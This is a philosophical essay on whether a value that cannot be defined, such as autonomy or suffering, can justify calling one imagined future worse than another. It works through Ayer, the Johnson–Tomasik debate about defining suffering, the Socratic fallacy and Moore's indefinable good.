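# Can an Undefined Value Show That a Future Would Be Worse?

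## What it means for a value to be undefined

Judgements about the future often rest on words such as dignity, autonomy, meaning and flourishing. People say that a society would be worse without one of these, just as they might say it would be worse if it were poor or sick. But doctors and economists have fairly settled ways of telling who is sick and who is poor, and nobody has anything as settled for dignity. Philosophers have long disagreed about what follows when someone condemns something by appeal to a value but cannot say how to detect that value. The disagreement belongs partly to epistemology, the study of what people can know and how, and partly to value theory, the study of what is good and what makes one thing better than another.

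In an imaginary future A, people run their own lives. They choose their work, their friends and where to live, and they put up with their own mistakes. In future B, people report somewhat more satisfaction, but others make their decisions for them. Someone says that B is worse because it lacks autonomy. A critic asks her for a test that would show whether autonomy is present in a society or in one person's life, and she can't offer one.

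The example deliberately makes satisfaction easier to measure than autonomy. Anyone can ask the people in B how satisfied they are and average the answers, but the speaker has no comparable measure of autonomy. Satisfaction is also higher in B, the future she considers worse. If she cared about autonomy only because people who run their own lives tend to be more satisfied, she would have to prefer B.

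### Terminal and instrumental values

Autonomy is an instrumental value for someone who values it only for what it leads to, and a terminal value for someone who values it for its own sake. In psychology, the two terms go back to the American social psychologist Milton Rokeach, and mostly to his 1973 book. Rokeach defined a value as an enduring belief that some way of behaving, or some end state of existence, is preferable to its opposite. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, cites self-respect and pleasure from Rokeach's list of 18 terminal values, and politeness and courage from his list of 18 instrumental ones. Homant (1967) had already used both terms in *The Meaning and Ranking of Values*, a master's thesis that Rokeach supervised.

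Rokeach's line runs between states and conduct, which is not quite the line between ends and means. Honesty is on his instrumental list, yet plenty of people value honesty for its own sake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, drew the line strictly by ends and means in a blog post, and his is the sense that matters for futures A and B. The example in Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) is a man whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to give her penicillin and he wants her to live, and English uses the same word "want" for both. A simple model of choice keeps them apart. It has a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and a probability P(o | a) of each outcome o given each action a. The expected utility of an action is then

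EU(a) = Σ U(o) · P(o | a), summed over all outcomes o.

Let U be 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies. Let her chance of living be 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without. Giving penicillin scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3, so the man gives it. U depends only on whether she lives, so all of penicillin's value comes from the probabilities. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would stop wanting to give it, even though U would not have changed.

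Philosophers usually speak of "intrinsic value" rather than "terminal value". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the idea by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good for their needs to be satisfied, and perhaps that is good because it pleases them. If we keep asking why, we eventually reach something whose goodness does not derive from anything else. Many writers treat "intrinsic" and "terminal" as synonyms. Christine Korsgaard objected in 1983 that "intrinsic" conflates having value as an end with having value because of what a thing is like in itself, apart from its relations to other things. The pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be worth having for its own sake, but only because of its history, which is a relation. Terminal value corresponds to value as an end.

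The difference between the psychologists and the philosophers is larger. Rokeach studied what people value, which researchers can find out with a survey. The speaker who says B is worse is making a claim about B rather than about her own attitudes. She means that B would be worse even if everyone in it had stopped caring about autonomy, and we can't determine whether that is true by surveying people's attitudes.

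Not everyone accepts that there are terminal values. John Dewey thought that an end in one setting is a means in another, so he considered it a mistake to draw up a timeless list of ends. Monroe Beardsley held that nothing has value for its own sake, because even if something did, we could not know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this goes too far, since something could have such value even if we could not know it.

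### Why the demand weighs more on terminal values

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that rest is good for a bad back. "Rest" is a loose word that may or may not include reading in bed or taking a slow walk. The doctor can leave that open because the goal is a healthier back. She can try one regime and then another and see how the back responds, so she has much less need for a definition.

Results can also help someone define autonomy when she values it as a means. If the claim is that people who choose their own jobs do them better, an investigator can look at their work and adjust what she counts as "choosing" until it picks out whatever makes the difference. Someone who values autonomy as an end has to recognise it without this help. If she wrongly classes a life as autonomous, nothing that happens afterwards will correct her, because she wasn't relying on autonomy to produce anything.

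In Yudkowsky's model, hospital records can correct the 0.9 and the 0.3, but not the 1 and the 0. U can only be applied to an outcome that somebody has already sorted as "sister lives" or "sister dies". That sorting is so easy that readers may not notice it in this example. If the categories were "people are autonomous" and "people are not autonomous", the critic would be asking how to sort the outcomes.

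This difference has limits. Checking a means against its end helps only if people can recognise the end, and a doctor who recommends rest for the sake of "flourishing" still has to explain what flourishing is. People also mistake one kind of value for the other. Gloor (2015) points out in *Means and Ends* that an instrumental value can pass for a terminal one when the two reliably go together, and recommends thought experiments that separate them. For example, people can test whether biodiversity matters in itself by imagining a rare rodent species whose loss would have no consequences.

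Futures A and B hold satisfaction equal, but not much else. People in B might lose the ability to make decisions, or be helpless if those who decide for them become cruel or stupid. The speaker has to set these risks aside and ask whether B still seems worse. If it does, autonomy is a terminal value for her. She may find it hard to be sure, and Yudkowsky is pessimistic about how well people can identify their own values.

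### Four conditions that go by one name

Someone who complains that a value can't be defined may mean any of four things, and any one of these can be true without the others.

The word may have no verbal definition. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was "game". In the passage of the *Philosophical Investigations* that appears in Futility Closet's *Family Resemblance* (2020), Wittgenstein tells his reader to look at board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic games, without assuming that they must have something in common. He expects the reader to find a whole series of similarities and no single shared feature. Nobody hesitates over chess all the same. (G. E. Moore's famous claim that "good" has no analysis into simpler concepts, as "vixen" has into "female" and "fox", is about a different word. A person could define autonomy to everyone's satisfaction and still agree with Moore about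 "good".)

Grief, by contrast, has an adequate dictionary definition (deep sorrow at a loss, usually a death) but no measurement procedure. A questionnaire will produce a score, but if a widow scores low and her friends can see that she is distraught, they will doubt the questionnaire.

"Bald" is easy to define as having little or no hair on the head, and anyone patient enough can count the hairs. But there are borderline men whom informed people disagree about or can't classify, and counting more carefully doesn't help. Philosophers call such words vague, and have several competing theories of why they lack a sharp boundary. A vague word still has cases where it clearly applies and cases where it clearly doesn't.

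The last condition, that there may be no agreed cases at all, is much more serious. Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist, illustrated something close to it with an invented word in *The Elimination of Metaphysics Through Logical Analysis of Language* (1932). Someone announces that some things are "teavy" and others are not, but can't say how to find out whether a particular thing is teavy. Carnap's story is only about a missing test. If people also sorted a tray of objects into teavy and not teavy, their piles matched no better than chance, and nobody could show that anybody else had gone wrong, then the word would be truly empty, and any application of it would be as good as any other.

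The speaker's silence about autonomy is consistent with all four conditions. The critic can learn more by asking her and several other people to judge cases, instead of asking her for a test. He could ask whether a prisoner in solitary confinement has less autonomy than a householder, then ask the same about a patient who does whatever her doctor tells her and a man who asked his parents to pick his wife. If people agree about the prisoner but disagree about the patient and the husband, "autonomy" is vague in the way "bald" is. If they disagree just as much about the prisoner, it is like "teavy".

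Two studies from Rokeach's circle are relevant, though neither asked people to judge specific cases. Homant had 264 people either rate the words on Rokeach's lists on standard scales or write down what the words brought to mind, and compared the results with those for ordinary words of similar frequency. The ratings showed agreement for both lists, but the associations tended to agree only for the instrumental values, which concern conduct, and not for the terminal values, which concern ends. So the words for ends do seem to have less settled meanings than the words for conduct. They still have meaning, though, since one person can think of "flag" and another of "holiday" on hearing "freedom" and both can agree that a prisoner doesn't have it.

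The other, odder result comes from Hollen's *The Stability of Values and Value Systems* (1967), which reports an attempt to make students' rankings of the values steadier by adding a short defining phrase to each word. When the students ranked the values again seven weeks later, the rankings were less steady with the phrases than without them. This is weak evidence, because Hollen found the scales noisy, and ranking values by importance is a different task from recognising them. But it counts a little against the assumption that people handle a value better once somebody has defined it for them.

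### Definitions, criteria and measures

The critic asked for a test, which is easily confused with a definition or a measure. Drink-driving law shows how the three differ. A definition gives a word's meaning, such as "impaired by alcohol" for "drunk." A criterion is a general test that settles whether the word applies in any given case, and many countries use a fixed blood alcohol limit. A measure is a procedure that yields an amount, such as a breath test. A hardened drinker may be over the limit and still drive steadily, and a badly calibrated breath-testing device may give the wrong reading for anyone.

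Having a definition, a criterion or a measure doesn't guarantee having the other two. "The tallest person who ever lived" has a perfect definition, but nobody could now apply it. A home pregnancy test provides a criterion, because it gives a yes or a no, but it doesn't measure an amount. Counting hairs measures something relevant to baldness but doesn't set a cut-off. People often manage without any of the three by making what philosophers call case judgements, which are verdicts on a particular example that don't appeal to a definition.

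Some philosophers deny that the three are separate. Carnap treated "What does this sentence mean?" and "How is it to be verified?" as the same question, so that a word has no exact meaning until someone supplies its criterion. The physicist Percy Bridgman identified a concept with the operations used to measure it, which is the idea behind an operational definition. Anyone who holds a view like this will take the speaker's lack of a test to be a lack of meaning, while those who keep the three apart will want to know which one she lacks.

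According to General Research Corporation's *The ECHO Method and the Study of Values* (1968), the psychologist Ralph White defined terminal values operationally, counting as ends only those values that a person did not go on to defend. The rule is easy to apply, but people also stop defending a value because they are tired or can't find the words. A researcher following the rule would count those values as ends even when they aren't.

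### "Worse" is a comparison

The speaker said that B is worse than A, which leaves open whether B is bad and how good a society can get. Philosophers call this relation betterness, and it can hold between two things even when nobody knows how good either one is. Similarly, a traveller who picks up two suitcases can often tell which is heavier without knowing what either weighs or having a definition of weight.

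Even some accounts of what a value is rely on comparison. Rokeach defines a value in terms of a state being preferable to its opposite, without mentioning whether the state is good. The German philosopher Max Scheler, as Steinert describes him, believed that feeling gives us the relation "better than" directly, which is a strong claim. In 1912 Moore compared a world containing nothing but pleasure with a world that had slightly less pleasure but also contained knowledge, love, the enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities. He found it absurd to call the first world better. Futures A and B closely resemble Moore's two worlds, and he compared those worlds while holding that "good" cannot be analysed at all.

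A comparison may need less than a full account of the good, but how much it needs depends on what the speaker means. If she means that B is worse than A in one respect, autonomy, then B must have less autonomy than A, and less autonomy must be worse when everything else is equal. She doesn't need to know how much autonomy either future contains, or where autonomy begins.

She may instead mean that B is worse overall. Since B has more satisfaction, she must then also hold that the loss of autonomy outweighs that gain. The suitcase example doesn't show how to weigh autonomy against satisfaction, because the suitcases differed only in weight.

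## The argument that an undefined value cannot condemn a future

The speaker who prefers future A says that B is worse because it lacks autonomy, but she admits that she has no test for autonomy. Her critic concludes that she has given no reason to think B worse. He could mean that she hasn't said anything about B, that she can't know whether her claim is true, or that nobody could base a decision on it. People who make this objection tend to switch between these complaints, even though they rest on different assumptions.

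The semantic version concerns meaning:

1. Nobody has a criterion for autonomy.
2. A word has a meaning only if somebody has a criterion for it.
3. So a person who calls B worse "because it lacks autonomy" has put a meaningless word where her reason should be.

The epistemic version concerns knowledge:

1. Nobody has a criterion for autonomy.
2. People can know whether a word applies to something only if they have a criterion for it.
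3. So nobody knows that B lacks autonomy, and nobody knows that B is worse for lacking it.

The practical version concerns choice:

1. Nobody has a criterion for autonomy.
2. A value can guide a choice only if the people choosing have some way of judging which option does better by it.
3. Without a criterion, people have no way of judging this for the options they actually face.
4. So autonomy can't guide a choice between A and B.

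The speaker grants that she has no criterion, so the dispute is over what follows from that. Carnap, who dismissed "teavy" as meaningless, would have accepted the second premise of the semantic version, and so would Bridgman. The idea that knowledge requires a criterion is much older, and philosophers who reject it call it the Socratic fallacy. The practical version depends mostly on which options people face.

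The semantic version is the most ambitious. If it works, the epistemic one works too, because the speaker has said nothing that anyone could know. The reverse doesn't hold, since people can understand a claim that nobody can check. People can also have guidance without knowledge. A hiker who merely suspects that one of two wells is foul will drink from the other. And someone who knows a good deal about autonomy may still get no guidance from it. For example, the speaker may be quite sure that a prisoner in solitary confinement has less autonomy than a householder, but have no idea which of two bills on compulsory pension saving would leave citizens with more.

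### Ayer on words of value

In 1936, A. J. Ayer published the most famous argument that people state no fact when they call something bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, he wrote it at 24, and it established him as the leading English representative of logical positivism, the Viennese movement to which Carnap belonged.

Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic*, starts from the principle that a sentence states a fact about the world only if some observation would count for or against it. He then asks what observation could test "stealing is wrong". A survey could test it if "wrong" meant "generally disapproved of", and a psychologist could at least try to test it if "wrong" meant "productive of less happiness than the alternatives". Ayer rejects both definitions, because a person can say that some popular action is wrong, or that some pleasant thing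 is bad, without contradicting himself. Other philosophers had concluded that people detect wrongness by a kind of intellectual intuition. Ayer answers that this makes moral statements untestable, since what one person finds certain another finds doubtful or false.

Ayer's own solution is that "wrong" expresses disapproval and doesn't describe anything. Someone who tells a thief "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that the thief stole the money. The word "wrongly" adds disapproval, as a tone of horror or some exclamation marks would. Ayer calls such words "pseudo-concepts". He thinks that people who seem to argue about values are really arguing about facts, such as the thief's motive or the theft's consequences. If they agree on all the facts and still disagree about the theft, they have no arguments left, and Ayer observes that they usually resort to abuse.

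Suppose the speaker now gives her critic a perfect definition of autonomy, say the share of the decisions about a person's life which that person makes. Ayer would accept "people in B have less autonomy" as a statement of fact. He would still hold that when she adds "and so B is worse" she is only expressing disapproval, so the definition hasn't helped her. Her critic has the same problem if he prefers B for its satisfaction. However precisely he measures satisfaction, Ayer would hold that "B is better" only expresses approval.

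Ayer's argument applies to any claim that something is "worse", whatever the reason given, so it can't show a problem specific to undefined values. A critic who relies on it must also give up the claim that a future in which everyone starves would be worse than the present, unless he means only to express his feelings.

Ayer also makes a point that doesn't depend on his theory of meaning. Intuitions conflict, and he thinks that without a criterion for deciding between them, an appeal to intuition is "worthless as a test of a proposition's validity". This is close to the epistemic version of the argument, but it applies only where intuitions conflict, and nobody disagrees about the prisoner in solitary confinement. Ayer would have given moral agreement little weight, because he attributed it largely to a shared upbringing. But the critic asked the speaker how she recognises autonomy, and people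 can agree that the prisoner lacks autonomy without agreeing that this is bad, since some of them may think he deserves it.

In 1979 an interviewer asked Ayer what was wrong with *Language, Truth and Logic*, and he replied that its main defect was that "nearly all of it was false". *Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic* (2010) disputes that and instead blames the overly simple and aggressive way he presented the issues. One well-known difficulty is that no observation seems to count for or against the verification principle itself.

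### Johnson against the Foundational Research Institute

The same objection that is made to autonomy was also raised against suffering in 2017. People who distrust autonomy as a value often recommend using suffering instead, because they say everybody knows what suffering is.

The Foundational Research Institute was a small group in Berlin that wanted to reduce suffering in the near and far future. It worried especially about futures with vastly more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. One of its founders, Brian Tomasik, also held that no objective fact settles what counts as suffering. In July 2017 Mike Johnson argued in *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach* that nobody could sensibly combine this view with that worry. Johnson worked at the Qualia Research Institute, which had a rival programme. He thought that every experience corresponds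 to a mathematical object, and that the more symmetrical the object, the more pleasant the experience. He believed that suffering had an exact definition science could find, and that Tomasik had talked himself out of looking for it, so he wasn't asking anyone to stop caring about suffering.

Tomasik thinks that consciousness is just certain things that brains do, and that "conscious" is a loose label for them. *Dissolving confusion about consciousness*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, shows a picture of a table and then one of a rock on a beach. The rock doesn't look like a table, but people having a picnic might eat off it, and then whether it is a table depends on what we decide to call one. He thinks that asking whether a digital mind is "really" conscious is much the same. Whether insects suffer is "up to us" in the sense that we have to decide which brain processes to count.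 Once we have, biologists can find out whether insects have those processes. He says the same of justice. People argue about what it is, but once they have a definition, how just a society is becomes a question of fact.

Tomasik (2013) doesn't think that we are entirely free to choose what we mean by suffering. In *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, he contrasts suffering with mass, where the question of what has it and how much has a well-defined answer. We have to choose what we mean by suffering, but most of us feel obliged to choose in a regular way, so that two things which differ only trivially get similar concern.

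Johnson responded with an analogy. Suppose someone called "gnireffus" ("suffering" backwards) the most terrible thing in the cosmos and urged everyone to prevent futures full of it, then explained that it has no privileged definition and that nobody can objectively tell whether a physical system contains any. Johnson admitted that the parallel wasn't exact. He had used a similar one in January of that year, while arguing with Tomasik in the comments under an earlier post of his. In that version, people opposed "blegblarg", which they couldn't define but knew when they saw it. Johnson thought that blegblarg could never be a rallying cry, because one person's blegblarg would be another person's "blargbleg".

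He also drew a general principle from gnireffus, that people can care about a thing only to the degree that they can define it objectively. This is hard to believe, because parents care a great deal about whether their children are happy, yet few of them could define happiness nearly as well as they could define a triangle.

Max Daniel, the institute's executive director, replied that if "suffering" has these defects, so does "table", and nobody finds it a problem to talk about tables. Tomasik had made the same point in January. He noted that biologists get on with their work although "life" has a fuzzy boundary, and that injustice strikes many people as bad although no physicist could define it. He also disputed the idea that nobody could campaign against something they only know when they see it. He suggested that Johnson try replacing "blegblarg" with "obscenity", which people do campaign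 against.

Obscenity is an awkward example for Tomasik. It shows that people will organise against something they can't define, but a cause can attract many supporters who don't know what it covers. Prosecutors have used the word against novels that schools now assign, which is the kind of problem Johnson had in mind.

### Words far from home

Johnson also had an answer to the "table" example. If a word gets its meaning from its place in a network of ordinary uses, an idea he credits to Wittgenstein, then people should expect it to lose meaning when they take it outside those uses. Wittgenstein's example was the claim that it is five o'clock on the sun, which we can't understand just by knowing what five o'clock means on Earth. The institute wanted to talk about suffering in artificial minds, simulated brains and even video game characters, which are far from ordinary uses of the word, such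 as describing patients in a hospital.

In January Johnson had given "protons oppress electrons" as an obvious example of stretching a good word too far. Tomasik wouldn't call it nonsense. He conceded that such words lose much of their meaning when we apply them to fundamental physics, but thought the question was whether they keep enough of it to engage our sympathies, even slightly.

This is Johnson's strongest objection to the comparison with tables. Nobody needs to know whether the picnic rock is a table, because the answer makes no practical difference. One commenter on Johnson's post said that tables would be a problem too if philosophers seriously debated their edge cases.

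Tomasik had already described a situation in which they would. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik* (2016) records his discussion with Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at that grant-making organisation. Tomasik imagines an agent that wants there to be as many tables as possible. It can't shrug off borderline cases. It has to decide whether an electron is a table to some minute degree, because the universe contains roughly 10^80 electrons. Tomasik gave no figure for the degree, but suppose it were 10^-60. The electrons would add up to

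10^80 × 10^-60 = 10^20 tables,

which is far more than the agent could ever hope to build. If the degree were exactly 0, they would add up to nothing.

Muehlhauser thought that an undefined value should be treated as 0 for practical purposes. He pointed out that a person with a taste for contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to feel even slightly drawn to sea slugs. That seems right about architecture, but somebody still has to decide where to cut off the scale. If a future contains enough disputed beings, that decision could settle whether the future is good.

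### Duels of intuition

Johnson also complained that Tomasik's view leaves people with no way to settle disagreements. Tomasik is convinced that animals suffer a great deal. Yudkowsky, whose general view of the mind is similar, is confident that they don't, because he thinks they lack higher-order reasoning. If there is no fact about what suffering is, each man can only report his intuition. Johnson added that a theory that can't settle whether dogs and monkeys suffer has no chance of settling whether artificial minds or aliens do.

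Tomasik accepts much of this. In his 2013 essay he quotes Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley, who observe that most people will agree that humans have emotions and viruses don't, but may disagree about insects, fish or unborn infants. Sloman and Chrisley say this disagreement isn't empirical, because the parties can't agree on what new evidence would settle it. Tomasik concludes that the parties differ over which features of a mind to emphasise. The notes of his conversation with Muehlhauser contain only a modest remedy for clashing moral intuitions, which is that both people could learn many more facts and see how their intuitions changed.

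However, a theory that settles disagreements is easy to invent. The theory that only creatures heavier than ten kilograms suffer, for example, would settle every dispute about insect suffering. A commenter on Johnson's post argued that quick answers to hard cases don't count in favour of a precise theory, because wrong answers don't help. They also proposed judging a definition by how well it extends our preferences about central cases. Another commenter pointed out that dualists and panpsychists (who think that everything is conscious to some degree) can't tell from their theories which creatures are conscious either, and guessed that at least 70% of the work is empirical.

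Johnson asked Tomasik what makes one definition of suffering better than another. Tomasik hoped for agreement among our empathy, our principles of non-discrimination and what we learn from cognitive science. Johnson replied that opinions can't converge on the truth unless there is a truth to converge on. He is right, but opinions can converge for other reasons. Drivers in each country have converged on one side of the road, though neither side was correct beforehand. People with similar nervous systems and sympathies might settle on a definition of suffering in a similar way. Their agreement would help them act together, but it wouldn't be evidence that they had discovered anything, and a population with different sympathies could settle on another definition without making a mistake.

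That possibility alarmed Johnson. In January he had imagined later generations redefining suffering until some future movement worked to maximise what we now call suffering. Tomasik answered that an exact definition would not protect against this, since people can know precisely what suffering is and still stop caring about it. Johnson mostly agreed and had no real answer.

### An evil that could justify anything

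Johnson's gravest warning is about three beliefs that he found together throughout the institute's work. Its researchers seemed to think that suffering is what is bad, that it is critically important to rid the universe of what is bad, and that suffering has no objective definition, so each of us must define it for ourselves. Johnson thinks a person can safely hold any two of these beliefs, but that all three together would justify anything. He was careful to add that the institute's people had always been thoughtful and cooperative.

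This fear has a precedent. In 1793 the French revolutionaries passed a Law of Suspects that ordered the arrest of "enemies of liberty", among others, and left local committees to identify them.

But an undefined evil justifies anything only if people may draw its boundary anywhere, and Johnson tried to show that on Tomasik's view they may. If suffering consists in certain computations, someone has to say which computations a physical system is carrying out. Johnson argues that no fact settles this either, so that on some contrived reading of its movements, a shaken bag of popcorn simulates a person being tortured. A commenter doubted this, because whoever worked out the reading would have to do essentially all the computing themselves. Tomasik agrees that there is no single correct reading, but in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering he suggests giving more weight to readings that are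 simple and reliable, and that would still have fitted if things had gone differently. The popcorn reading would presumably get little weight by these criteria.

Tomasik sometimes made his view sound less moderate. In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, Tomasik (2014) calls how we conceptualise consciousness "a sort of spiritual poetry", and Johnson replied that other people can write different poetry. In the January exchange Tomasik even suggested that anyone wanting a precise definition of suffering could use "whatever Brian says is suffering". Yet when Johnson worried that people would adopt odd definitions to conclude that animals feel no pain, or that pain matters less in one race than in another, Tomasik said that they would be shifting the goalposts. His objection relied on the fact that people already apply "suffering" to a great many cases and would notice if someone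 stopped.

If we can partly choose the boundary of a value, we may choose it in the way that legislators choose the age of majority. Some parliaments have set that age at 18 and others at 21, and neither choice is a mistake, but a parliament that set it at 4 would have misunderstood what an adult is. Legislators can choose among the borderline ages because everyone agrees that much younger people are children and much older people are adults.

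### What the invented words leave out

One of Tomasik's colleagues at the institute, whom Johnson addresses as Kaj, wrote that he was sceptical of Tomasik's view that suffering is impossible to define objectively. None of Kaj's three papers in progress presupposed it. Tomasik said that he would still focus on suffering if conscious experience turned out to be "real" in the sense he denies, because he is moved by a visceral sense of how bad extreme suffering is. The two disagreed about whether suffering has an objective definition but worked together on reducing it, which would be hard to explain if they needed the definition to recognise suffering.

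They didn't need a definition because people already agree on some cases of suffering. Suppose Johnson had given ten readers cards describing a child with a burned hand, a man passing a kidney stone, a lobster in a boiling pot, a trapped wasp and a brick. The readers could only have guessed which cards described blegblarg. But they would all have said that the child and the man were suffering and the brick wasn't, and then argued about the lobster and the wasp. "Gnireffus" sounds absurd for the same reason as "blegblarg". Johnson explains that its opponents can't define it, and never gives an example of it. If they could point to the child with the burned hand, their campaign would no longer look silly.

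Johnson relies on agreed cases himself. In January he told Tomasik that setting cats on fire is unambiguously bad, and that any definition of suffering that implied otherwise would be wrong. Although he already had his own theory about symmetry, he judged this case without it and used the case to test definitions. Someone who can reject a definition because it gets a case wrong must be able to judge the case without relying on a definition, so the second premise of the epistemic version is false.

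Johnson could reply that our judgements about burning cats respond to something real that scientists have yet to describe. He compares suffering to electricity, and points out that engineers couldn't have built transistors if one definition of electricity were as good as another. He may be right, but his reply would then explain how people recognise suffering without a definition, so he would be conceding that they do. Muehlhauser also does without a precise definition in his 2017 report on consciousness for Open Philanthropy. He defines consciousness by example and assumes that its boundary is fuzzy, like that of "life", rather than sharp, like that of "water".

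A critic who accepts all this has to give up the semantic version for any word with agreed cases, including "autonomy" and "suffering". He can keep it for words that fail the card test, which may well include some of the words people use to condemn the future. Someone who complains that a future society would lack "authentic vitality" should be able to give a few examples of societies that have it. If she and her friends can't agree on any, the critic may fairly treat the phrase as Carnap treated "teavy".

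The epistemic version of the argument still holds in borderline cases. If the authorities in B choose everyone's work, friends and home, the speaker can say that its people lack autonomy as confidently as she says it of the prisoner. If they only choose everyone's pension plan, she can't claim to know that its people lack autonomy, because people who understand the word would disagree. Even when people agree, they can be wrong. Surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic into the 1980s, partly because many doctors agreed that newborns didn't feel pain as adults do.

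The practical version of the argument holds up best. In daily life, most cases are clear, or little depends on the unclear ones. A remote future might consist almost entirely of unclear cases, and psychologists can test whether people's judgements about such strange worlds are stable. Someone who condemns such a future is partly stating a decision about what counts as an instance of the value. Other people could decide differently without making a factual mistake, so she has to defend her decision, perhaps by showing that the unclear cases share whatever makes the clear ones matter.

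Her critic can't avoid such decisions by switching to a simpler value. Tomasik recalls in his 2013 essay that in 2005 and 2006 he found ethics relatively straightforward. He thought that happiness was good and suffering bad, and that they were hard to measure mainly because the instruments were poor. He later realised that even someone who cares only about happiness and suffering must decide which parts of a brain count, whether a larger brain counts for more, and what to regard as conscious. The people in B report more satisfaction than the people in A, but anyone who calls B better because of those reports has already made some decisions of this kind, at least about whose reports to collect.

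## Recognising cases without a definition

Philosophers have been asking for criteria since Plato. In his dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets Euthyphro, who has come to court to prosecute his father for murder. The father had tied up a hired labourer who had killed a slave, and left him in a ditch, where he died. Euthyphro's relatives say it is unholy for a son to prosecute his father. Euthyphro is sure they are wrong and boasts that he knows exactly what is holy, so Socrates asks him what holiness is.

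Euthyphro answers that holiness is what he is doing now. Socrates objects that he asked for the single form all holy things share, rather than one or two examples, so that he could use it to tell whether any given act is holy. He says people need such a standard because they can settle disagreements about numbers by arithmetic, and about size or weight by measuring or weighing, but have no such procedure for right and wrong, and so become enemies when they disagree about them. The critic who can average the satisfaction in future B, but is offered no test for autonomy, has much the same complaint.

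Socrates was asking for more than the critic, who would be content with a list that sorted every case correctly. Cohen, in *Socrates on the Definition of Piety*, points out that definition was still a new topic for philosophers, and that Euthyphro might well have thought it enough to find a formula that picks out all and only the holy things. One of his attempts is that the holy is what all the gods love. Socrates gets him to agree that the gods love holy things because they are holy. If so, a list of what the gods love would sort every act correctly, but it wouldn't explain what makes any of them holy.

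### The Socratic fallacy

In 1966 the British philosopher Peter Geach accused Plato's Socrates of holding two beliefs about any general term T:

- A person who knows that something is T must be able to give a general criterion for being T.
- Nobody can work out what T means from a set of examples.

Suppose Socrates and Euthyphro both accept these assumptions. They have no criterion for holiness, so neither knows that any particular act is holy, and they can't test disputed acts. They have also agreed that it is no use collecting likely examples to see what they share. Geach concluded that such a discussion is futile, and that they could learn something only by luck, because they can't tell whether they mean the same thing by "holy".

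Geach thought that the belief about knowledge was false. "We know heaps of things without being able to define the terms", he wrote, and he thought a set of examples might explain a term better than a formal definition. Futter traces the point back to Wittgenstein's *Blue and Brown Books* and to two earlier scholars of Plato.

Several scholars have replied that Socrates wanted a definition only for hard cases such as Euthyphro's. On their reading, anyone can see that a soldier who stands his ground is brave, and only the expert, who must also judge the strange cases, needs a definition. Wolfsdorf, in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, doesn't think the texts support this. In *Hippias Major*, Socrates says someone mocked him for calling some parts of speeches beautiful and others ugly when he couldn't say what the beautiful is. Nothing suggests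 that the speeches were unusual. Wolfsdorf also examines 32 passages in which scholars have found Socrates claiming some ethical knowledge. He accepts only five, none of them from a dialogue in which Socrates is looking for a definition.

William Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, agrees that Plato held the belief about knowledge, but thinks it harmless. Plato's word for knowledge is *episteme*, and a person has *episteme* of something only if he can explain it. Someone who can't say what courage is can't fully explain why the soldier's act is courageous, so he lacks *episteme* that it is. He may still be right, and may have good grounds for confidence. Examples can also still be useful. Prior compares the search for a definition to other kinds of classification. People gather alleged examples, trusting that at least some are genuine, look for a criterion that fits, and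 then use it to reject the false ones. They can do this without knowing at the start that any of the examples is genuine.

This defends Plato but doesn't help the critic. If knowledge requires an explanation of this kind, the speaker doesn't know that a prisoner in solitary confinement lacks autonomy. But by the same standard a widow's friends don't know that she is grieving, and they still have good reason to visit her. The critic said that without a criterion the speaker had given no reason to think B worse. That conclusion requires the ordinary sense of "know", and in that sense Geach seems to be right that we know heaps of things without being able to define our terms.

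Prior also says that Socrates used this method of collecting examples and asking what they share. But Wolfsdorf counts 25 proposed definitions in six dialogues and finds only one clear case of it, when Socrates lists several kinds of brave people and asks the general Laches what they have in common. Far more often, Socrates uses an example to refute a definition. When Hippias says that the beautiful is a beautiful young woman, Socrates replies that she isn't purely beautiful when compared with a goddess.

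### Moore's two worlds

Most of the things Geach had in mind might have definitions that nobody has found yet, but G. E. Moore thought that "good" has none. To define a thing, in his sense, is to say what parts it has and how they fit together. We can explain a chimaera to someone who has never heard of one by telling him that it has a lioness's head and body, a goat's head growing from the middle of its back and a snake for a tail. He will understand because he already knows what lionesses, goats and snakes are. We could define those in turn, but we could not go on defining for ever, so some notions must be too simple to define. Moore's example was yellow. A physicist can tell us which vibrations of light correspond to it, but nobody would have found those vibrations without first noticing that yellow looks different from other colours.

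Moore argued that "good", like "yellow", can't be defined, and he did so by testing proposed definitions. Suppose "good" means "pleasant". Then asking whether something pleasant is good would be asking whether something pleasant is pleasant, which is silly. But people do ask whether certain pleasures are good, and the question doesn't seem silly. Moore expected the same result with any other definition. Philosophers call this the open question argument.

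One standard objection is that a correct definition can tell people something new about a word they have used all their lives, because they can use a concept without being fully aware of its content. "Good" might be such a concept, and the question might seem open only because we haven't yet seen what we mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), defenders of Moore reply that a correct definition stops seeming new once we have accepted it. But even people who become convinced that only pleasure is good don't come to feel that "pleasure is good" merely states what a word means. More than a century of argument has produced no consensus on whether "good" has a definition, but both sides assume that people can use the word without being able to define it.

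Moore was willing to rank whole worlds by this quality. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick had written that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore says that he does. He asks his reader to imagine two worlds in which no human being has ever lived or ever could. One contains whatever the reader most admires on Earth, such as mountains, sunsets and the sea, in exquisite proportion. The other is the ugliest world the reader can imagine, "simply one heap of filth". Moore thinks it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that we ought to do what we could to produce it rather than the other.

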